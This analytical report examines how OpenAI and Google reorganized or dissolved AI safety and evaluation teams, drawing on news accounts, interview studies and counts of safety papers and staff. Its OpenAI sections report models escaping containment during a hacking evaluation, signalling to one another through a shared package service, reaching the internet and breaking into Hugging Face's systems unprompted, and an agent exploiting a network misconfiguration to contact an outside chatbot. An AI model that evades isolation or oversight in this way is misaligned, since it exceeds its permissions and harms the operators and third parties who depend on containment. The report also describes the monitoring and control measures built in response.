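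OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI also gave no schedule. Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that, according to one person familiar with the work, the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.6% of the total in the fourth year.

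### The missing computing power

The team never received close to 20% under any interpretation, according to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn. It got a much smaller share through the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the team lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

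Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The account is still fairly strong because it describes specific refusals and names the executive who delivered them, and because Leike publicly complained about computing power.

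The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortages had existed from the start. If so, Sutskever's absence can't fully explain them, because the team was short of computing power even when he, a co-founder, was in charge.

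In either case, the team's access failed while it still had its name, about 25 members and a public promise.

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

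### Where the researchers and their work went

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded. Leike had already gone there to continue similar research, and Sutskever had started a new company, Safe Superintelligence. McGrew and Murati, the two executives Kahn named, announced their departures that September, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*.

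Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated exit. This is one critic's estimate, but it is consistent with the departures that are known by name.

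OpenAI lost Leike to Anthropic, but he could pursue much the same questions there, perhaps with more computing power. The end of Superalignment therefore probably did less damage to the field than to OpenAI. This would not be true of disbanding a team that tests one company's unreleased models, because its members would lose access to those models when they left.

OpenAI answered that safety work belonged throughout its research. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was folding the team into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". According to Kahn, this meant more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. A month earlier, Google's Pichai had also mentioned a feedback loop when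 he moved responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) summarizes the dispute. Companies argue that safety work should happen everywhere rather than in a separate team, while critics think a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. Superalignment complicates the critics' argument, because it was a dedicated team with a famous leader and still did not get the resources. But it does not support the companies much either. Someone who tests next month's model can work well beside its developers, but research on how to supervise a system that does not exist yet contributes nothing to next month's release, so a product-minded research group can easily postpone it.

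### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI next broke up two teams that did quite different work. One, AGI Readiness, advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for increasingly powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had worked at OpenAI for more than six years. The teams he ran there had started the company's outside red-teaming programme, led work on its first system cards and published research on regulation.

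Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more freedom to publish. He thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publication and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but for him the limits had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased, and to seem less biased, in his writing about AI policy. He had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he did not expect the company's leaders to disagree.

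Obsolete's *End of an Era* presented his departure as another sign that the old OpenAI was dead. His own account was much friendlier. He still recommended working there and expected the company to keep increasing its investment in safety. He had some reason to be polite about colleagues he would need to deal with in his new work. But his wish for independence is believable, and it would have been hard to satisfy at any AI company, however it organized its teams.

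OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread the other members over several teams. One member, whose work had included tests for dangerous capabilities, left soon afterwards and told colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place for that kind of work. Brundage was also handing over some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment.

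The Mission Alignment team's name was misleading, since the team was meant to keep the company, rather than its AI models, in line with OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. According to Data Phoenix, it explained that mission to employees and the public, and checked that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with it. When OpenAI dissolved the team, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) described it as working on safe and trustworthy AI systems. Another version of the same TechCrunch story, which Ftrain quotes, describes a team "designed to communicate the company's mission". The second version is closer to the other accounts.

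Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news in February 2026. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". By August he had left the company. In less than two years, some of the AGI Readiness projects had passed from Brundage to Achiam, then lost Achiam's team and Achiam himself. Nobody seems to have published what became of those projects.

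The safety teams OpenAI has dissolved did different work, so headlines that count them group together different kinds of losses. When Superalignment ended, OpenAI lost a concentrated research programme. When AGI Readiness ended, it lost an adviser who could tell the board what was missing. Closing Mission Alignment may have weakened internal discussion of the company's purpose, but it is unlikely to have affected any model tests.

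### The Preparedness team

OpenAI's closest counterpart to Helen King's group at Google is Preparedness, a team that evaluated models for catastrophic risks before release. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes the December 2023 document that set out the roles of the team and a Safety Advisory Group. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reports that in July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to another research role. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, became the team's leader that year.

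The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Scandinaro now works on self-improving AI.

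The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams each took responsibility for a subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether these specialists are still a team. TNW warned that no single group now sees all the risks together, which matters if, say, a model's skill at hacking makes it easier to get around the safeguards against biological misuse. But if all the specialists report to Jain, she can still compare their results, and they share a manager who is responsible for safety, which is better than each answering only to the head of a product.

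The change was part of a larger reorganization, which OpenAI described as streamlining while it prepared to sell shares to the public. In July it had merged safety back into research, and its previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left. Preparedness was older than Mission Alignment and had a different job, although CTech calls Mission Alignment and AGI Readiness its predecessors. Preparedness was also the only one of these teams whose evaluations directly concerned whether a particular model was safe to release.

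### Two incidents and two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two failures. In the first, some employees were using a model that could work on a task for a long time, and OpenAI paused access after the model did things that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on this behavior, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

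The second, more serious failure happened during a risk evaluation. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

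日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents that were supposed to be separate from one another communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages. All of them could reach the service, and they used it as a message board by writing files to it. They also reached the internet through it. OpenAI began to treat the matter as a security incident on July 5, a day after the service had become unstable and stopped. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their own investigations.

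On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about a coming model called Astra, which seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman had acknowledged that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

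According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses detectors inside the model to check every piece of text it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Fortune (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, said OpenAI knew this and designed its training to reduce the risk.

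OpenAI had to use the system a month later, on September 20, when an agent working on a training task exploited a mistake in the network settings of its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, the staff missed their own deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

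By November the company also had a central switch for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, even if the individual researcher's program cannot. The switch speeds up carrying out that decision but does not help a tired employee at night decide whether an alert is serious enough to interrupt an expensive training run, which may have been the slower part in September.

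### Reviews from training to release

In November 2026 OpenAI set out its full procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The procedure divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. A model first stays in isolated research systems without internet access. It then goes to employees, who use it for real work, and finally to customers.

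During research, OpenAI protects against a model's risks mostly by isolating and monitoring it, since the company doesn't yet know how the model will behave. Once employees use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so isolation is no longer enough. Before employees start using it, OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying past coding jobs. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

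OpenAI's review of models before staff use them is stricter than anything in Google's published framework, which allows most internal use without approval. But it is less clear who can refuse approval. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, the advisory group made recommendations that the company's leaders could "approve or reject". Unless the new rules have changed this, OpenAI's safety experts still advise and its executives decide, much as at Google, though OpenAI names the bodies involved.

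OpenAI's September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. This would require evidence much earlier than Google's rule for safety cases, which mainly concerns models that have reached a critical level and are about to be released. However, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

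### Did the safety work survive?

Some of OpenAI's safety work clearly outlasted the dissolved teams, including the Preparedness Framework and the advisory group, both created by the end of 2023. The framework already required strong safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, which was part of the reason for the August slowdown. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. Someone at OpenAI had therefore run the tests, reported an inconvenient result and persuaded the company to act on it, within weeks of the disputed change to Preparedness. OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

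The new containment measures are harder to credit to the surviving safety work. Before July, OpenAI monitored some training and internal use, but not every run in which a model could use tools. By November it was monitoring all use of frontier models in research. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how it moved training offline and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines. OpenAI presents many of these changes as a response to the Hugging Face incident. A company whose safety staff had enough influence might have made them earlier, although other developers may have had similar undiscovered weaknesses.

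None of the dissolved teams had the job of securing research systems, and OpenAI's reported change to Preparedness came after the break-in. The best argument for a connection between the dissolutions and the incident is that Superalignment, with the computing power it was promised, might have learned how to train models that don't try to escape from a test. But Anthropic kept a large alignment group throughout these years and has not solved the problem either.

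Some of the team's ideas are now part of OpenAI's ordinary operations. The 2023 plan proposed using AI to evaluate other AI and looking inside models for signs of trouble, and the 2026 monitoring does both. It is not known whether former members of the team built it or others arrived at the same methods. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The resemblance to the 20% promised in 2023 is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. But the company now devotes substantial computing power to an immediate safety problem, after reportedly refusing much smaller requests for research on a distant one.

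Long-term alignment research is the part of OpenAI's safety work most likely to have suffered. In its November document, eight months before Superalignment's deadline for solving its central problem, OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The company is still investing in alignment. But a serious incident can persuade executives within weeks to pay for monitoring, while research that takes years needs support through long periods without incidents.

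### OpenAI's teams and Google's evaluators

Google's evaluators kept their colleagues and their leader but got new managers. At first, most members of OpenAI's dissolved teams got new colleagues as well as new managers, and some soon left. Later changes at Google should therefore be easier to trace. If King's group shrinks from 90 people to 40, former members will know and may tell a journalist. When a company spreads 25 researchers over a dozen groups, even the researchers may not know how many of them still work on the original problem.

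Superalignment's experience also weakens an assumption behind the Google staff's objections, because it shows that staying at DeepMind would not have guaranteed the evaluators what they needed. The team sat in OpenAI's research organization, close to the people who built its models, and managers there still refused it computing power. However, the evaluators mainly feared losing information about Gemini, and nobody reported that Superalignment lacked information about OpenAI's models.

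The Hugging Face incident gives more weight to their worry about distance. The models escaped during the kind of evaluation that Google's group may also have to run, since its members worried about their ability to spot cybersecurity threats. A team that tests a model's hacking skills with its safeguards turned down has to know which services the model can reach and who can stop it at night. The people at Google who know this presumably work for DeepMind or the infrastructure teams. They could brief the evaluators regularly, but someone would have to arrange it, and they might not think to tell the policy department about a small change to a shared service.

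Superalignment's experience is also a reason to put less trust in Google's reported assurance that the evaluators would keep their access to DeepMind's computing resources. OpenAI had publicly promised its team a percentage of computing resources, but the team could not tell how much it should receive or when. The accounts of Google's assurance give no amount and do not mention who would decide if the evaluators asked for more.

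## What people who worked in such teams report

Leike criticized OpenAI publicly when he left, but most people who do safety or ethics work at technology companies never publicly criticize their employers. Outsiders know about their working lives mainly from anonymous research interviews. The interviewees mostly dealt with problems such as bias in ordinary products, not with weapons tests. Their answers still help in judging Google's transfer because they explain how people without formal power get changes made and how a reorganization can make that harder.

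### Who the researchers asked

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the researchers, later ran Twitter's machine-learning ethics team. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers and product managers, and 21 of them were in the United States. More than half worked on responsible AI by themselves rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs. The researchers labelled the ideas in each interview, grouped similar labels into themes and looked for connections between the themes.

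*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies. The researchers looked for recurring problems in the answers, then reread them in light of the theory that organizations often adopt policies they don't follow in daily practice. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The refusals probably distorted the sample, but it is hard to say in which direction, because contented employees may not have bothered to reply and those with the most serious complaints may have signed agreements not to talk.

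*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, around the time Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team and Google released Bard. Because such teams were so unstable, the researchers included people who had left the work within the previous three years. Two of the researchers labelled ten interviews separately and discussed where their labels differed, then one of them labelled the rest. They did not seek out legal or policy teams, so the study offers little evidence about working in a department like global affairs.

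*Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) draws on interviews and on observation of people at work in Silicon Valley. The interviewees included heads of policy and legal teams as well as engineers and responsible-AI leads, according to Stanford HAI. Metcalf, Moss and boyd explain in *Owning Ethics* that to "own" a project, in company jargon, is to be responsible for it, often across several divisions.

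Rakova, Ali, Ahlawat and their colleagues all found some interviewees through other interviewees, who may have recommended people with similar opinions. Complaints from people who have left or are unhappy probably carry too much weight in this research as a whole. This is less clear for the earliest study, whose interviewees had been with their employers for more than five years on average.

### What a reorganization breaks

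Several people told Ali and colleagues about frequent "reorgs" of their own teams or the teams they worked with. One, an intern, had three bosses in three months. He had no access to what the company had already learned, which would have helped him avoid repeating old projects. He thought managers believed they could run "constant A/B tests on your personnel", as they compare two versions of a web page to see which users prefer.

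This is the only reorganization the study describes in any detail, and an intern knows few people at a company anyway. There is better evidence on how much the work depends on contacts, which a reorganization can cut. One person who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but "no actual responsibility for any product". Its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on. An early member of another team spent much of the time getting to know product staff, and relied on "folk knowledge" to find out which systems needed an audit and which had too little data for one. Often only developers with a personal interest in the subject and some time to spare cooperated.

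Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but if it is at all typical, such a team may have only a handful of useful contacts in a company of tens of thousands. The team could then lose much of what it knows about upcoming products if its manager or department changed.

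King's evaluators are in a stronger position than most of these interviewees. Google's rules require their assessments, so they don't have to find a sympathetic developer who will involve them. But the rules don't protect their informal contacts with the Gemini developers.

Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, once moved safety staff from its research divisions into a central section. *Preparing Fermilab to Carry Out the P5 Plan* (2024), a critical account of the laboratory's management, describes the subsequent loss of some key people and confusion about whom to contact.

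### Personal standing and personal cost

Several people told Rakova et al. that their seniority made coworkers listen to their concerns. Others relied on a network of people who trusted them. A data scientist who volunteered for responsible-AI work had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the responsible-AI team to talk to each other.

One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees asked around before presenting results to find out who had the most influence on a product team, so that the right people would attend. Another learned each team's jargon and almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics", offering instead to help make a better product.

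Someone who moves to another department keeps this kind of standing, at least for a while. An evaluator who has worked with the Gemini developers for years can still call them from global affairs. A person hired into global affairs next year will have no such history and fewer chances to build one. Any damage from the transfer might therefore appear only as new people replace experienced ones, well after the first few months.

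A team's standing also depends on results that managers recognize, and harm that never happened is hard to count. Data & Society (2020) lists this among the main difficulties for ethics owners, because Silicon Valley's usual measures don't capture their work. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing down its product, and he never saw any good enough. Google's evaluators might escape some of this pressure in a policy department, which has no product to launch. But a policy manager might more easily appreciate a useful briefing for legislators than a better test for chemical weapons.

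Raising problems can be hard on the person who does it. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected that if a problem surfaced close to a launch, he would be the one to spot it and would have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Other interviewees said the strain was worse for women and members of minorities, who often felt they had to speak up. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a similar "ethical fatigue" among AI practitioners, one of whom said that ethics "always takes a back seat to delivery".

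The worst consequences fall on people who report wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds that reporting harmed careers in 43 to 57% of its cases, which come from several industries. Four whistleblowers received death threats, and only 13% had reported anonymously. These disputes were much more serious than an argument over a reorganization, so the figures greatly overstate the risk of objecting in a meeting. But they suggest why an evaluator might hesitate to use the reporting channel that SB 53 requires, even with the law's protection.

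### More professional, still short of staff

Conditions seem to have improved since the first interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the early studies, individuals often did ethics work on their own initiative. Studies from 2023 on describe more specialized jobs and routine tests, and some companies considered good documentation when judging employees' performance. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

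But in more than 120 of the 161 studies, companies gave the work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. Practitioners described teams with far too few people, tests squeezed into a product team's schedule, and burnout. Agreement among so many studies is fairly convincing, although Deng and colleagues include five Microsoft researchers, and all nine authors had published studies of this kind.

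The review also shows that this research can establish little about effects. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Interviewees can describe losing contact with developers, but they usually can't know what a model would have done if the contact had continued. None of the studies seems to have followed a team through a transfer and checked whether its tests missed more problems afterward.

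### Inside the product groups or above them

The interviews offer some support for both arrangements. Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics staff in product or engineering groups learned more about upcoming products and could plan their work around the riskiest ones. People told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well when they happened early, while the design could still change. Teams that came for advice after training a model were more likely to resent the delay.

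The study closest to the work of Google's evaluators comes from China. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They found that resistance and inertia in organizations made the testing less effective, and recommended building it into the whole development cycle instead of adding it at the end. Doing so would be harder for testers in another department. However, more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and only about six worked on AI risks inside technology companies.

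Most of the evidence for central arrangements concerns rules. A few people in Ali and colleagues' study worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They usually liked this system because it caught problems that product teams had missed. But a director at a large technology company, who had never consulted the company's fairness team, said small teams could not keep auditing every product. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said internal review boards and close work with legal or policy teams had helped them. When the researchers presented their first results at a workshop, several groups of participants recommended a power to veto an AI system, with no other considerations able to override the veto.

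Being close to lawyers and policy staff may also help. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners often win support by pointing to a regulation, and that this works especially well where a company already has strong legal and compliance departments. Some practitioners also work with trust and safety teams to feed users' complaints into their audits.

Ahlawat and colleagues report that product teams listened when ethics staff talked about the law or product quality, so the staff concentrated on problems they could present in those terms and had trouble getting action on others. Under such conditions, Google's studies of chatbot users would be harder to defend than its tests for weapons risks.

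The interviewees asked for early contact with developers and a review that developers could not skip, and a company can provide both from either place.

### Turner and Kirsch on DeepMind

Two DeepMind researchers wrote under their own names in 2026 about Google's contract with the Pentagon, though neither account is about the transfer of the evaluators. Alex Turner, who resigned over the contract, described his attempts to stop it or limit its terms. He wrote a 25-page proposal with two main limits: people would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force, and nobody could use the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already under investigation. Under the proposal, a review body of seven senior employees would advise on contracts. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to the AI staff would show that they had.

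Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis on April 1, and Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not answer his first message. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would hear nothing for months. He then offered the senior staff to fly to London to answer questions, and again got no reply. Google signed the contract in late April. According to press reports Turner quotes, under the contract the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner considers the "should not" wording non-binding.

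He is open about the limits of his account. He didn't quote private messages, so readers can't check his descriptions of them, and he allows that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence. They were also dealing with an unrequested proposal from a researcher whose job was something else, while the company was negotiating with the Pentagon. A risk evaluation required by Google's own rules should get more attention than such a proposal. Still, the episode shows that a researcher in the laboratory could have its chief executive's attention and get no decision from the policy staff. The policy staff belonged to DeepMind at the time, so distance between departments was not the cause.

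Hassabis said in an interview that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He said the company still had to respect international law and human rights, and that a project's benefits had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Managers told employees that giving the government access to commercial models on standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". In February, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner himself mentions this as a sign that some internal reviews can stop a project.

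The broader disagreement is about trust. Hassabis once tried and failed to win DeepMind a more independent legal structure within Google. He later said in an interview for a book that "safety isn't about governance structures", because a board might not do the right thing in a crisis and rules written years in advance would probably draw lines in the wrong places. He decided it was better to earn the trust of Google's leaders and be in the room when they made decisions. Turner answers that a person in the room faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to lose. Andreas Kirsch, who was still a research scientist at DeepMind, independently reached a similar conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*, arguing that trust cannot replace formal oversight.

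Kirsch's agreement matters because, unlike Turner or OpenAI's Leike and Brundage, he had not left. People who resign are a small and unusual group. Hundreds of Google employees signed the letter against the contract, but Turner knew of only one other person who quit over it. Most of the signers presumably had mixed feelings or could not afford to leave, and have published nothing.

Turner's proposal still required some trust. It had Google's chief scientist appoint all seven members of the review body, and Turner was counting on Jeff Dean, who then held the post and had publicly supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean left Google in August, and a successor less interested in the subject could have appointed people who never objected to anything.

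## Safety papers, staff numbers and release reports before and after the moves

Nobody seems to have interviewed Google's evaluators about their work since they moved, but outsiders can still count a company's papers, staff and safety reports before and after such a move. The first full safety report Google published after the transfer covered a wide range of risks and came out fairly promptly, so these counts show no sign yet of the decline that staff feared. However, it is only one report, and Google probably did much of the testing for it before the team changed departments.

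### Counts of safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined this as technical research on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They checked the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles, keeping a paper from the server if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. They then put each paper into the category that fitted it best.

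The largest category, with 31 papers, covered better ways to train models on human judgments. Another 19 papers were about interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside a model to work out how it reasons. Only nine were about safety evaluations, the category closest to the work of Google's AI responsibility team. Three companies published those nine papers over 31 months, so a year without any from Google would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

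The survey by Delaney and colleagues ends about two months after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. Research takes months to write up, so papers from those two months mostly reflect work done while the team existed. The survey's totals therefore can't show whether OpenAI's output fell afterwards.

They also considered which topics companies have a commercial reason to study. Training on human judgments began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would probably continue it whatever happened to its safety teams. They expected companies to do less on three neglected topics, including deliberately creating misaligned models to study, on which they found only one paper. Superalignment had planned to do this work, so the end of the team may have done the most damage in an area where almost no papers existed.

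In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much wider definition and a longer period. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, including 383 from the companies. To compare institutions, they divided the credit for joint work, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

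On that basis, Google had 969 papers on generative AI of all kinds, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell across the field between 2023 and 2024, and fell particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention as possible reasons that the company may have been holding back research from competitors and that DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of Gemini.

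This fall, which followed Google's merger of Brain into DeepMind in April 2023, is the closest either count comes to a change after a reorganization. But the count includes all generative AI papers, and safety papers may have fallen less or not at all. The race with OpenAI was also a cause of both the merger and the growing secrecy, so Google might have published less even if it had kept two laboratories.

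The data for OpenAI continue for about ten months after Superalignment ended. The company's 64 papers average about one a month across all subjects, so a single team finishing two projects at once could look like a surge in safety research. Missing papers can also distort the results. Strauss and colleagues' figures leave out about 13,000 citations to a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, compared with a recorded total of 17,709 for all the company's papers. Delaney and colleagues corrected their survey after a programming error caused them to miss relevant papers.

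A reorganization can change the number of papers credited to a laboratory even if its researchers keep publishing at the same rate. Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain's papers before the merger but included the combined laboratory's papers afterwards. The 2026 transfer could instead lower the count. A survey using the same rules might miss papers that evaluators now sign as employees of Google rather than Google DeepMind, unless DeepMind also put those papers on its website. Strauss and colleagues avoid this problem by treating Google and DeepMind as one institution. The best way to repeat the count for the AI responsibility team would be to track its members by name.

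The team's research on chatbot users is especially hard to track by counting papers. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as persuasion, sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and addictive features. After dividing the credit, they found the equivalent of six company papers in more than five years. Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation study belongs to this small field. If Google stopped such research, the count could hardly fall, but outsiders would lose one of their few sources on the subject.

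Nobody seems to have repeated either survey for the period since March 2025. A new survey would still provide little evidence about the transfer, because most papers that appeared by early December 2026 must have begun inside DeepMind.

### Counts of staff

Figures for staff come from former employees, journalists and the companies, who count different things:

| Group | Earlier count | Later count | Who counted |
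|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 30 | About 16, August 2024 | Kokotajlo, a former colleague |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | About 30, 2020 | About 7, October 2022 | Platformer |
| Microsoft's responsible-AI staff | Nearly 350, May 2023 | Over 400, end of 2023 | Microsoft |
| Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Not published | 1, November 2022 | Lum, a member of the team |
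| Google's AI responsibility team | About 90, August 2026 | Not published | Wall Street Journal |

Kokotajlo's estimate is the best known. He had worked with these people and was in a good position to know who had left, but he gave round numbers and decided for himself who counted as working on AGI safety. If he was off by up to two people, the loss was between 40% and 53%, which is still large. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of other OpenAI researchers who left over the same months, since AI companies constantly hire from one another. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the remaining 16 were still doing the same research.

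Accurate numbers could support either the claim that safety work at Microsoft had grown or the claim that it had shrunk.

For Google, the useful figure would be how many of the 90 still work on risk evaluation in August 2027. Someone with a list of the team's members from before the move could estimate this from professional networking profiles.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's safety reports allow a better comparison because the company publishes them repeatedly and dates them. The worst delay on record came well before the transfer, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit the following year.

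According to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that the company considered the release "experimental". Google also said it had tested the model internally, but it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had been involved.

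The card appeared 22 days after the first release, on April 16. In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised more reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". According to PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing until Google updated it on April 28, and the update did not name the testers. After another update on May 9, the card's introduction no longer included the promise of regular reports. Google's full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17, 84 days after the first release.

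Google said it would publish a full report once per model family. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune, worried that versions adapted for tasks such as coding might then get no separate results, even though they can behave quite differently from the original model.

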